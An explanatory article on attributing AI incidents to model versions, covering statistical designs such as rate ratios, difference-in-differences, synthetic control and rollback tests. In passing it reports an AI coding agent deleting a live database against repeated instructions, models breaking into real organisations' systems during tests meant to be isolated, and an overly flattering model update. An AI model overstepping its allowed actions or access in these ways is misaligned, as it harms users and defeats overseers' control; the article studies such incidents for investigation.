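# Using model version changes to find the causes of AI incidents

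## What a change of model can reveal about an AI incident

Companies regularly replace the models inside their AI products. If harmful events become more or less common after a replacement, and the rest of the product has stayed the same, that is evidence that the model helped cause them. Investigators can use this evidence to work out whether the fault behind an incident lay in the model, the product built around it or the organisation that runs it.

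Suppose a company replaces the model behind its public chatbot on a Monday, and by Thursday users are posting screenshots of harmful medical advice of a kind nobody had reported before. The timing suggests that the new model is the cause, but any one of several other changes could have produced the same screenshots. Engineers may have rewritten the chatbot's instructions to suit the new model, and in the same week the company may have loosened a filter or opened the service to people who ask riskier questions.

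A real case with some of these features occurred in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments on the social network X. The Grok team said that a software update late on 7 July had restored outdated instructions, which stayed in the system for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model" (NewsNation, *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*). In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) pointed to another change, made over the preceding holiday weekend, when xAI told Grok in its public instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

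If xAI's account is right, anyone who blamed a new model would have been wrong. Even so, Czopek thought Grok's training had probably contributed, and a different model might have responded harmlessly to the same stale instructions. To find out, someone would have to give those instructions to another model and compare the responses.

### Model, deployment and organisation

The *model* is the trained network. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, distinguish it from other models. The *deployment* is everything around the model in use, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's message), the settings, tools and filters, the software that serves the answers, the users, and the procedures that staff follow. The *organisation* is the company or public body that decides what to release, how much testing to pay for, who is responsible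 for the product and how quickly to act on complaints.

One incident can involve all three layers. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, a program in which a language model decides which commands to run, deleted a customer's live database although the user had repeatedly forbidden unapproved changes. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the case offline from public reports in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. The model chose the destructive commands. The deployment gave the model access to the live data because development work and the live site shared one database. People had either chosen that arrangement or left it in place.

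*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes differently, into system factors, contextual factors and "cognitive errors", meaning observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. It counts both bad training data and a bad system prompt as system factors, because both stay the same from one use to the next. Anyone using version changes to find causes has to treat the two separately, because a company can replace the model and keep the prompt, or do the reverse.

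An *incident* here is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count both, but note that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The OECD's definition, which Ezell and colleagues adopt, covers only events that led to harm and classifies those that plausibly could have as "hazards". The wider definition is more practical for comparing versions because serious harm is rare, and near misses give an investigator more events to count.

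A *version change* is the replacement of one model by another in a product, whether or not the company announces it. Many go unannounced. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, describe how DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it went through several versions. All nine developers in their sample offered model names with dates or other version labels, but only two published a central list showing which dated model a general name currently referred to.

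Even a dated model name may not identify exactly what is running. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), researchers sent identical prompts to the same dated version of GPT-4.1 on two occasions to test whether the results of a fairness audit would still hold. They could not see what OpenAI was running under that name, so they planned to report any difference only as a change in the responses they received.

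### The counterfactual question

To use this method, investigators must judge whether the incidents would have occurred if the old model had stayed in place. They can't observe this directly, because the new model was in use the week after the replacement. To estimate what would have happened, they need a comparison, such as the week before the replacement or a group of users who kept the old model a little longer.

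If two models were deployed with the same system prompt, filters, users, staff and management, and only the weights differed, any difference in incidents beyond what chance would produce must come from the weights. Such a result would establish a *model-level cause*, meaning a property of the model without which the incidents, or the excess of them, would not have occurred in that deployment. The definition is limited to that deployment because the same model behind a stricter filter might have harmed nobody.

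The model may still be a cause of incidents that would have happened without the change, because the old model may have had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues turned 96 reported incidents into 108 offline tests and ran five current models on each. In 18 of the tests, all five models caused the harm. Replacing one of the five with another might have changed little in those cases, although a model that recognised the danger would have avoided the harm.

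Companies seldom replace a model for research, so most of the available comparisons are *natural experiments*, in which a change made for other reasons allows a comparison like that of an experiment. Researchers already use new models in this way, mostly to study users. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) compared daily posts in an online community for people with AI partners before and after the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and measured whether the mood jumped on that date and whether its trend changed afterwards.

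*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses the arrival of GPT-4 on WildChat, a public chat service that had until then offered only GPT-3.5, to study how people worded their requests. Users chose whether to try GPT-4, so those who switched may already have differed from those who stayed. Incident investigators will face the same problem.

Raw incident counts can mislead because the amount of use changes too. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, such as conversations held or miles driven. Suppose a chatbot gives 12 harmful answers in 100,000 conversations in the week before a new model arrives, and 30 in 250,000 conversations in the week after. The count has more than doubled, but the rate is 12 per 100,000 conversations in both weeks. A popular new release could raise the count this way by attracting more use, even if the new model is no worse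 than the old one.

A *confounder* is something that changes with the model version and also affects incidents, so an investigator can mistake its effect for the model's. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) contains a clear example from a design platform, though the outcome was technical faults, not harm. Midway through the study, the platform stopped spreading requests over several models and moved to a single newer one. In the control group, which did not get the feature being tested, server errors fell from 1.303% to 0.328%. The researchers declined to treat the drop as a measure of the upgrade's effect because traffic and season had also changed.

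Sometimes an outsider cannot tell whether the model changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots every day. In late September 2026, Mistral moved the study's account to a new interface. Its chatbot's average score for presidential actions then fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its comments on them became almost three times as long. Mistral did not state which model the new interface's "Think" mode used, so the shift could have come from a new model, a new system prompt, new settings or all three.

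The deployment around a model is seldom completely fixed, and outsiders can rarely check whether it has changed. Abraham and Bucknall list system prompts, safety classifiers, document retrieval, tool access and request routing among the things a provider can alter without modifying the model's weights. The organisation also changes. For example, staff may watch a new release more closely than an old one and so record more incidents, even if the true number is the same.

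### Models or their surroundings

Researchers and practitioners disagree about what causes most AI harm, and version changes can help test their claims case by case. Some think the main cause is defects in models. A defect can follow a model into every product that uses it, and since safeguards sometimes fail, the model has to behave well without them. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives this view some support. It examines a random sample of 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and links 89 of them to "AI failures", more than to any other mechanism.

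The opposing view is that incidents arise mainly from how people integrate, oversee and use AI. A system that works as designed can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, blamed the biggest AI failures of 2025 on weak controls, unclear ownership and misplaced trust.

Hoffmann's work can support either side. She also concludes that a system's context and governance predict harm better than its capabilities do. But capability is not the same as freedom from defects, and a weak model can be badly flawed. Her category of AI failure also includes errors, malfunctions and bias anywhere in the system, so the model was not necessarily at fault in all 89 cases.

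A result from Wang and colleagues also needs careful interpretation, because how much the model matters depends heavily on which models one compares. In their tests, differences between the rebuilt situations accounted for 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and differences between models for only 2%. But the situations ranged from deleted databases to misdirected payments, while the models were five current ones with many failings in common. Even so, across all the tests, the share of runs that ended in harm ranged from 18% for one model to 33% for another. When the team gave older or weaker models the 51 tests in which none of the five had caused harm, those models caused harm in 23.

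In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests that were meant to have no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's disposition to act as its developers intend. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic revised its diagnosis and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively and pursued their task recklessly. It still believed that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

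Anthropic also ran a simulated reconstruction of one incident on several models. The model from the original incident took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic was unsure how well simulated results apply to real conditions. Still, such a large gap in the same scenario suggests that the model contributed to the incident. The open internet connection suggests that the deployment did too. An incident may require both a model prone to harmful actions and a deployment that allows them.

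### Where the evidence comes from

Using version changes to trace the causes of AI incidents is still a proposal, with no settled literature of its own. It draws on company post-mortems, incident investigations, causal statistics and product-safety practice.

The simplest evidence is a count of incidents before and after a change, relative to how much the model was used. In *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) come close to this with public data. They linked 210,840 Google Play reviews of the chatbot app Character AI to the app version current at the time, and flagged every release at which the average rating changed by more than 0.3 stars. However, reviews are not incidents, and many of the complaints were about adverts or trouble logging in. A new app release may also leave the model unchanged. Munira and Manikonda caution that they could not fully separate the effect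 of a version from outside influences.

Counts of actual incidents have a more basic problem because the version is usually missing. Hoffmann notes that outside observers generally cannot tell which model a harmful system was using, and Wang and colleagues found that few reports name it. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact model and system version, and they want developers to log what changed in each new version.

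Investigators can get other evidence if the company returns a product to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025 after an update made the model too flattering. They can then see whether the problem recedes. The company may also run two versions at once for different users. News, season and traffic are then the same for both groups, which removes several confounders that distort comparisons of one week with the next.

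Researchers can also run the same test on successive versions of a model. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same set of requests to persuade someone of something harmful. On requests about physical violence, the latest version tried to persuade about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. Such a test shows what a model tends to do, but it involves no real users, so it cannot show whether anyone was harmed.

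In a replay, investigators rerun the recorded or reconstructed events of an incident with one element replaced. *CARE* (2026) describes such a procedure for customer-service agents. Before anyone retrains the model because of a failed conversation, the system reruns the conversation where it can, varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently. If the reruns don't isolate the cause, the case stays labeled "multi-cause" or "unknown", so that the model does not learn to work around a broken tool.

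## How a shift in incidents becomes an estimate of the model's effect

Epidemiologists and economists have several designs for estimating what would have happened without a change, which they use mostly to evaluate laws and public health measures. Another design comes from drug safety research. The designs below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

This section uses a single invented example. A company replaces the model in its main chatbot, keeps the new one for eight weeks and then returns to the old one. Its second chatbot uses the old model throughout.

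| Product and period | Model | Incidents | Conversations | Incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main chatbot, before the change | old | 40 | 2.0 million | 20 |
| Main chatbot, after the change | new | 90 | 2.5 million | 36 |
| Main chatbot, after the rollback | old | 44 | 2.0 million | 22 |
| Second chatbot, before the change | old | 30 | 2.0 million | 15 |
| Second chatbot, after the change | old | 36 | 2.0 million | 18 |

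### The rate before and after

The simplest estimate is the rate ratio, which is the incident rate under the new model divided by the rate under the old one. With $a_0$ incidents in $N_0$ conversations before the change and $a_1$ incidents in $N_1$ conversations after it,

$$RR = \frac{a_1/N_1}{a_0/N_0} = \frac{90/2.5}{40/2.0} = 1.8$$

Incidents became 80% more frequent per conversation. Some of that could be luck, because counts fluctuate even when nothing has changed. A Stack Exchange question, *Comparing incidence rates*, quotes an approximate 95% interval from Rosner's textbook *Fundamentals of Biostatistics*:

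$$\exp\left[\ln RR \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a_0}+\frac{1}{a_1}}\,\right]$$

Here the interval runs from 1.24 to 2.61. The number of conversations does not appear under the square root, so precision depends only on the number of incidents. Ten times as many conversations with the same 130 incidents would leave the interval just as wide in relative terms.

Analysts usually treat an interval that excludes 1 as evidence of a real change, and this interval excludes it comfortably. But the formula accounts only for chance variation. To read 1.8 as the model's effect, an investigator must also assume that the rate would have stayed at 20 per million without the new model. Any confounder would break that assumption, and the investigator couldn't detect it from the two totals alone.

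### Trends that were already under way

Incidents may have been rising before the change. Suppose the company counted 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 incidents in the eight weeks before it, with 250,000 conversations each week. A straight line fitted to these counts and extended another eight weeks predicts about 92 incidents in 2.5 million conversations, close to the 90 the company observed. If the company had instead counted 5 incidents every week, the total before the change would still be 40, but the prediction would be 50.

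An interrupted time series uses the weekly counts to separate a jump at the change from a trend that was already there. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend Poisson regression when the outcome is a count. Adapted to incidents, the equation is

$$\ln E[Y_t] = \ln N_t + \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (t - T_0) X_t$$

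$Y_t$ is the number of incidents in week $t$, and $N_t$ is the number of conversations that week. The change happens at time $T_0$, and $X_t$ is 0 before it and 1 after it. The term $\ln N_t$, called an offset, turns the count into a rate and has no coefficient to estimate. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the slope before the change, $\exp(\beta_2)$ is the rate ratio at the moment of the change, and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope afterwards.

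The 2016 tutorial printed the last term without $T_0$, so $\beta_2$ in that version measures the gap between the old and new trend lines at the start of the study, long before the new model arrived. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini's corrigendum (2020) corrected the equation, but anyone who copies the original may misread the result.

Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of data, with 600 to 1,100 hospital admissions for acute coronary events in each month, they estimated that admissions fell by 11%. The design works well there because the ban began on a single day, the outcome responds quickly and every month has hundreds of cases. The invented chatbot has only three to seven incidents a week. A Poisson regression with a trend, fitted to the rising weeks, would predict about 117 incidents for the next period.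 This is more than the straight line predicts, because the regression assumes that incidents grow by a constant percentage. But an upward drift that small could easily be chance, and if it is, 50 is the better prediction.

Analysts also have to decide beforehand what shape of effect to expect, such as a sudden jump, a gradual rise or a rise after a delay. Lopez Bernal and colleagues discourage choosing the shape from the outcome data because that makes it easier to mistake random fluctuation for an effect. Analysts would normally expect a jump if a company moves everyone to a new model overnight, but a gradual rise is more plausible if users choose when to switch.

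In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They measured how often a conversation risked distorting the user's beliefs or values, or leading the user to act against those values. The rate rose around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise took place over several months, and the researchers concluded that the release alone could not fully explain it.

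The researchers tested whether a shift toward riskier topics explained the increase, and found that the rate had also risen within those topics. Other explanations remained possible. Users may have become more willing to disclose personal trouble. As models improved, fewer people may also have sent in ratings about basic failures, which would raise the share of every other kind of conversation in the sample.

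Investigators can check an estimate by rerunning the analysis with false dates. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) tested whether scientific writing changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then repeated the test with false release dates in January of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. The false dates often produced changes in the same direction, so the style was already drifting before the release. The real date gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons, which suggests that the drift sped up. If investigators find shifts in incidents of similar size in weeks when no model changed, they should distrust the estimate for the version change.

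Poisson regression also assumes that the variance of a count equals its expected value. This assumption fails when incidents cluster, for example when one user posts a prompt that gets around the safeguards and hundreds of others copy it. If the variance in the invented example were twice the expected value, the interval around 1.8 would widen to 1.06–3.05. Counts in neighbouring weeks also tend to be similar, and an analyst who ignores this will usually overstate the precision of the result.

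### A product that kept the old model

A time series cannot separate the new model from something else that happened in the same week. A product that did not get the new model can help, provided that the other event affected it too. In the example, the second chatbot went from 30 incidents to 36 with no change of model, a ratio of 1.2. Difference-in-differences removes that shared change. For rates, analysts often subtract on the logarithmic scale, which amounts to dividing one ratio by the other:

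$$\frac{RR_{\text{changed}}}{RR_{\text{unchanged}}} = \frac{1.8}{1.2} = 1.5$$

*Epidemiology of Rounding Error* gives the interval for a ratio of two independent ratios, which adds up the squared standard errors of their logarithms. With $c_0$ and $c_1$ for the second chatbot's incidents, the interval is

$$\exp\left[\ln 1.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a_0}+\frac{1}{a_1}+\frac{1}{c_0}+\frac{1}{c_1}}\,\right]$$

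The interval now runs from 0.81 to 2.76. Because it includes 1, which would mean no effect, the data no longer show that the new model made incidents more frequent. The estimate shrank because part of the increase also occurred in the second chatbot, whose model had not changed, and the interval widened because that chatbot's counts fluctuate too. The new model may still have caused harm, since the data fit a near tripling of incidents about as well as a slight decrease.

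This calculation is needed even though the main chatbot's increase is statistically significant and the second chatbot's, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.95, is not. That difference in significance doesn't establish that the two increases differ. *Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) describes the proper comparison, which tests the difference between the two estimates directly.

The choice of scale also matters. The main chatbot's rate rose by 16 incidents per million and the second chatbot's by 3, so subtracting gives an excess of 13 per million. SAS's *The STDRATE Procedure* adds the variances of two rates to get the variance of their difference. Adding the variances of the rates here in the same way gives an interval from about 0.5 to 25.5 per million, which just excludes zero. An analyst who chose the scale after seeing the data could therefore report either conclusion. Ratios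 are usually better when products start from different rates, since a surge in risky questions would probably raise both rates by a similar percentage. The analyst should commit to one scale in advance.

Both versions assume parallel trends, which means the two products would have followed the same course without the new model. Bonander, Humphreys and Degli Esposti (2021) note in *Synthetic Control Methods for the Evaluation of Single-Unit Interventions in Epidemiology* that nobody can check this directly. Analysts usually compare the trends before the change instead. Even products that had matching trends for months can diverge if the company adds a filter to only one of them. The comparison also fails if the change affects the second chatbot, as it would if users who disliked the new model took their riskiest conversations there.

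The daily survey in which Mistral's scores fell included this kind of comparison. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* tracked the gap between Mistral's scores and the average of four other models' scores on the same days. A news event should move all five models' scores, so a gap that opens for only one suggests a cause at that model's provider.

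### A weighted average of several products

A single comparison product may be a poor match. The second chatbot began with a lower incident rate than the main one and may serve different people. Synthetic control combines several unchanged products into a weighted average that resembles the changed product more closely than any of them does alone. The algorithm that Bonander and colleagues describe looks for weights $w_i$, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, that minimise

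$$\sum_k v_k\left(X_{1k} - \sum_{i \ge 2} w_i X_{ik}\right)^2$$

$X_{1k}$ is the changed product's value on characteristic $k$ before the change, such as its incident rate in a particular week. $X_{ik}$ is the same value for unchanged product $i$, and $v_k$ is the importance of a good match on that characteristic. The weights then stay fixed. The estimated rate without the change in a later week $t$ is the weighted average of the unchanged products' rates in that week:

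$$\hat{Y}_{1t}(0) = \sum_{i \ge 2} w_i Y_{it}$$

Suppose the company has a third chatbot, also on the old model, with a steady 30 incidents per million. An average that gives the second chatbot's rate a weight of two thirds and the third chatbot's a weight of one third is 20 per million before the change, the same as the main chatbot's rate, and 22 after it. The main chatbot's rate after the change is 36, which is 1.64 times 22. Matching a single average is weak evidence that the mixture is a good comparison, so a real analysis would need the mixture to follow the main chatbot's rate through many weeks before the change.

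Bonander and colleagues apply the method to a 2005 Florida law that extended the right to use lethal force in self-defence. They built a synthetic Florida from a pool of 15 states without such a law, giving New York a weight of 0.35, Maryland 0.26 and eight states zero. After the law, Florida's homicide rate was 22% above the synthetic one. To judge whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the analysis for each of the other states as if it had passed the law. Florida had the largest gap of the 16, relative to how closely each state's synthetic version had matched it before the law, which gives a p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625. That is the lowest p-value possible with 15 comparison states. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 19, and few AI companies have that many comparable products on an old model.

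The method also fails when the changed product had more incidents than any of the others, because an average of their lower rates can't match its higher rate. Random variation is another problem when incidents are rare. A product that averages 5 incidents a week will often record 2 or 8, and the algorithm may choose weights that reproduce this noise.

A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, applies synthetic control to invented data on an upgrade from one Claude model to another. The method needs a group that has not upgraded, because it averages members of that group to build the comparison. The tutorial recommends the method for upgrades that reach everyone at once, but in its data 25 of 50 customer workspaces stay on the old model for another ten weeks. The true effect in the data was 5 percentage points. Synthetic control estimated 8.3, with an interval that narrowly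 excluded the true value, while the plain before-and-after difference happened to be 5.2. The tutorial acknowledges that it had too many comparison workspaces for the number of weeks, which makes it easy to fit noise.

The available study designs depend largely on how a company releases a model. Another freeCodeCamp guide, based on a Netflix engineering post, recommends difference-in-differences for staged releases. When a score determines which model answers a request, the guide recommends comparing requests just above and below the threshold.

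### Taking the model away and bringing it back

In the example, the company returned the main chatbot to the old model and then recorded 44 incidents in 2.0 million conversations. The rate fell from 36 to 22 per million, close to the original 20. The ratio of the new rate to the previous one was 0.61, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.88.

This makes some rival explanations much less likely. If the rise had been part of a steady trend, the straight line through the first eight weeks would predict about 107 incidents in the third period, more than twice the number observed. A growing user base or a slow change in users' habits would also have had to reverse at the rollback. Pooling the two periods on the old model gives 84 incidents in 4.0 million conversations and a new estimate:

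$$\frac{90/2.5}{(40+44)/(2.0+2.0)} = \frac{36}{21} = 1.71$$

The interval is now 1.27 to 2.31. The old model's average comes from one period before the new model and one after it, and the periods are equally long, so a steady trend roughly cancels out.

A temporary disturbance could still explain the pattern, so the comparison with the second chatbot still matters. If that chatbot had another 36 incidents in 2.0 million conversations during the third period, the ratio of ratios would be 1.57, with an interval from 0.95 to 2.60. This evidence is stronger than before but falls short of the usual standard because the interval includes 1.

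Incidents can fall after a rollback even if the new model wasn't the cause. Companies tend to order rollbacks after a bad stretch, and an unusually high count tends to fall back toward the average anyway. If the company also restored the old system prompt, that could have caused the drop. The evidence is stronger if incidents rise again when the company reintroduces the new model, because the first rise, the drop and the second rise would then all have to be coincidences.

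In drug safety, dechallenge means withdrawing a suspected drug to see whether the reaction improves, and rechallenge means giving the drug again. *A pharmacovigilance study on patients of bronchial asthma in a teaching hospital* describes a typical grading, in which a "probable" reaction improves on withdrawal and a "definite" one must also return when the drug is given again.

The Naranjo scale, a questionnaire for judging whether a drug caused a patient's reaction, scores both steps. *Nature and prevalence of adverse drug reaction of antiretroviral medications* lists dechallenge and rechallenge among the subjects of the scale's ten questions, and *Herpetic anterior uveitis following COVID-19 vaccines* gives the scores. A reaction that began after the drug was given adds 2 points, and improvement after the drug is withdrawn adds 1. If the drug is given again, the score rises by 2 if the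 reaction returns and falls by 1 if it doesn't. The score also falls by 1 if another cause could explain the reaction and rises by 2 if none could.

Applied loosely to the chatbot, the scale gives 2 points because incidents rose after the change and 1 because they fell after the rollback. It subtracts 1 because the second chatbot's increase suggests another cause. The total is 2, which the vaccine report classed as "possible". If the company reintroduced the new model, saw incidents return and ruled out other causes, the total would be 7.

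*Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a case with that score, which counts as "probable", and shows how a rechallenge can mislead. The drug's level halves in about a week, so roughly a quarter of the earlier exposure remained when the patient restarted it after two weeks off. The report therefore treats the rechallenge as supportive rather than confirmatory. A new chatbot model's effects can also persist after a switch back to the old one. Users may keep habits they formed with the new model, and saved conversations or memories may carry its answers into sessions with the old one. Excluding data from the first days after each switch would reduce this problem.

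The scale was made for drugs, and there is no particular reason to use the same point values for software. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* notes that it also assesses one drug at a time and ignores interactions. This is a serious gap for AI, because a model may cause harm only in combination with a particular prompt or tool.

Even in medicine, people seldom carry out the full sequence. In *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients*, staff did not know in about 80% of cases whether the reaction had returned when the drug was given again. In *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the scale's ten questions were answered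 "unknown" more than 85% of the time. Doctors hesitate to give a drug again to a patient it may have harmed, and a company has a similar reason not to put a suspect model back into live use.

### How many incidents it takes

An investigator can work out in advance how many incidents a comparison needs. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of a given size with a 95% interval. If exposure is the same before and after the change, the number of incidents needed in the earlier period to detect a true rate ratio $R$ is approximately

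$$a_0 = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1+1/R)}{(\ln R)^2}$$

For a doubling, this requires about 25 incidents before the change and 49 after it. Adding an unchanged comparison product of the same size and initial incident rate raises the requirement almost fourfold, because that product's random variation also affects the estimate.

| True rate ratio | Total incidents, before and after only | Total incidents, with a comparison product |
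|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 35 | about 130 |
| 2 | about 74 | about 286 |
| 1.5 | about 200 | about 790 |

The invented example has 196 incidents across both chatbots before the rollback. If the new model made incidents 1.5 times as frequent, an analysis of that size would detect the increase only about a quarter of the time. The interval was therefore likely to include 1, as it did, even if the new model had this effect.

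Severe harms are usually far too rare to estimate the model's effect this way. If one occurs in every ten million conversations, observing 25 incidents takes about 250 million conversations before the change and as many after it. At 250,000 conversations a week on the main chatbot, the first period alone would last 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, and few companies keep a model nearly that long.

When counts are very small, the interval formula becomes unreliable and an exact calculation is better. If exposure is equal before and after the change and the model makes no difference, each incident is equally likely to fall in either period. Five incidents after the change and none before would then give a two-sided p-value of 1 in 16. Six and none would give 1 in 32, the first result below the usual threshold of 0.05. A company that had never seen a particular severe harm would therefore need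 six cases under the new model to reach that threshold, and waiting for them before acting would be reckless.

Investigators can partly make up for a shortage of incidents by counting warning signs, which are more frequent. Lopez Bernal and colleagues similarly suggest measuring a smoking ban's effect on smoking, because lung cancer takes too long to develop. In Sharma and colleagues' survey of 1.5 million Claude conversations, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, about 33,000 conversations before a change and 33,000 after it would be enough to detect a doubling. The researchers measured potential harm because they usually could not observe actual harm. A new model could change the two by different amounts, so investigators who rely on a warning sign also have to show that it tracks actual harm.

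### Different doses of the same version

When every user gets the new model on the same day, no group remains on the old one. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, a paper from Google, proposes comparing users of the same version with one another. New models seldom improve evenly. If one gets much better at coding and only slightly better at fiction, programmers and novelists receive different doses of improvement from the same release. Tribbia calculates the quality that user $i$ experiences in week $t$ as

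$$Q_{it} = \sum_c w_{ic}\, q_{c,v(t)}$$

Here $w_{ic}$ is the share of the user's activity in task category $c$, and $q_{c,v(t)}$ is the quality score that the version running in week $t$ has in that category. In Tribbia's simulated data, the final version scores 4.41 for coding and 3.77 for creative writing. Someone who spends 80% of their time on coding and 20% on creative writing experiences a quality of 4.28, and someone with the opposite mix experiences 3.90.

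The method then subtracts the average quality across all users of that version. The regression includes a separate term for each version, which accounts for advertising, press coverage and anything else that affected everyone alike. Tribbia also fixes each user's task shares at their values in the first seven weeks. Otherwise, if a better coding model attracted people to coding, their measured dose would partly reflect the model's effect on their behaviour.

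Tribbia tested the method only on simulated data, with 100,000 users, 26 weeks and three versions. The simulation contained a known effect of quality on how many days people were active, and the method recovered 81% to 88% of it. Leaving out the version terms reduced this to 63%, and using current task shares reduced it to 62%. Correcting for errors in the task shares brought the estimate to 102% of the true effect. But the same correction worsened the estimated effect on the risk that users would quit, raising it from 136% to 158% of its true size.

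The main assumption is that people with different task mixes would otherwise have behaved alike, after allowing for characteristics such as their subscription type and earlier activity. Tribbia acknowledges the risk that this is wrong. Programmers, for example, may use a chatbot on more days than novelists for reasons unrelated to its quality. The method also compares levels of quality between users, so it would produce an estimate even if an update had improved every category equally. To estimate the effect of a version change, an investigator would have to compare how much each user's or topic's exposure changed.

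Tribbia's outcomes are all forms of engagement. To apply the idea to incidents, a company would first have to replace the quality scores with each version's rate of harmful behaviour in tests, topic by topic. It would also have to allow for large differences in risk between topics. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. Comparing heavy users of the two topics directly would mostly reveal that gap. One way to remove it is to count incidents by topic and version:

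$$\ln E[Y_{cv}] = \ln N_{cv} + \gamma_c + \delta_v + \beta h_{cv}$$

$Y_{cv}$ and $N_{cv}$ are the numbers of incidents and conversations on topic $c$ under version $v$, and $h_{cv}$ is that version's rate of harmful behaviour in tests on the topic. The term $\gamma_c$ removes lasting differences between topics, and $\delta_v$ removes anything that changed for all topics at once. The coefficient $\beta$ is estimated from the remaining variation, and it is positive if incidents rose most on the topics where the new model did worst in tests compared with the old one.

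Suppose tests show that the new model in the invented example became worse at medical advice and stayed the same on everything else. Medical incidents rise from 20 in 500,000 conversations to 60 in 625,000, so the rate is 2.4 times the old one. Incidents on other topics rise from 20 in 1.5 million to 30 in 1.875 million, so their rate is 1.2 times the old one. The totals are still 40 and 90. Dividing 2.4 by 1.2 gives 2.0, with an interval from 0.94 to 4.27.

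A general rise in traffic or publicity would not explain why the doubling appears where the tests predicted it. However, splitting the incidents by topic leaves fewer in each group, and the interval still includes 1. The company would also have to confirm that it had not changed a medical filter in the same release, because $\delta_v$ removes only changes that affect every topic alike.

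## Incident records that name the software version

To calculate an incident rate for each version of a product, an investigator needs to know which version was running at each incident, when the incident happened, and how much people used each version. Few public records contain all three facts. Records about cars with driving software come closest, but missing mileage data in one set led to a widely quoted safety finding that turned out to be unsound.

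### Databases and reporting laws

Private groups run the best-known public collections of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, and the groups filter the submissions before publishing them. Wei and Heim call these databases a good first step, but note that they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. One likely reason is that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, and outsiders can rarely see which model a product was running.

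Laws that require companies to report incidents could fill this gap, because the company that runs a product can look up its version. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI: China, the EU, California and South Korea. The EU's AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents to national regulators. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state, and creates a hotline for the public.

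Such a report helps with version comparisons only if it names the exact version, and it helps outsiders only if the regulator publishes that detail. Companies may be reluctant to supply the version number because it ties an incident to a particular release. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both spread lessons and hold companies to account, because the prospect of a fine discourages openness. Even a complete incident report leaves out the conversations in which nothing went wrong, so the exposure has to come from a separate record.

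Databases that rely on public submissions also miss incidents that nobody notices or thinks worth submitting. Suppose a chatbot causes 100 incidents a month under both its old model and its new one. Under the old model, 5 of them reach the database each month, but under the new one 15 do, because it is in the news and attracts more interest. Recorded incidents would triple even though the chatbot had not become more dangerous. Dividing by the number of conversations would not help, because the error is in the incident count.

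Complaints about Tesla cars show how a change in reporting can be mistaken for a change in the cars. In late 2021, owners began telling the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that their cars were braking suddenly on open roads while cruise control was on. The agency had 99 complaints by the end of the year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened an investigation. Closing the case in June 2026, NHTSA (2026) observed that complaints had coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. By then the agency had 1,182 reports, while Tesla had 25,731. Because fewer than one report in twenty had reached the regulator, a modest change in owners' willingness to complain could have greatly changed the number of complaints it received.

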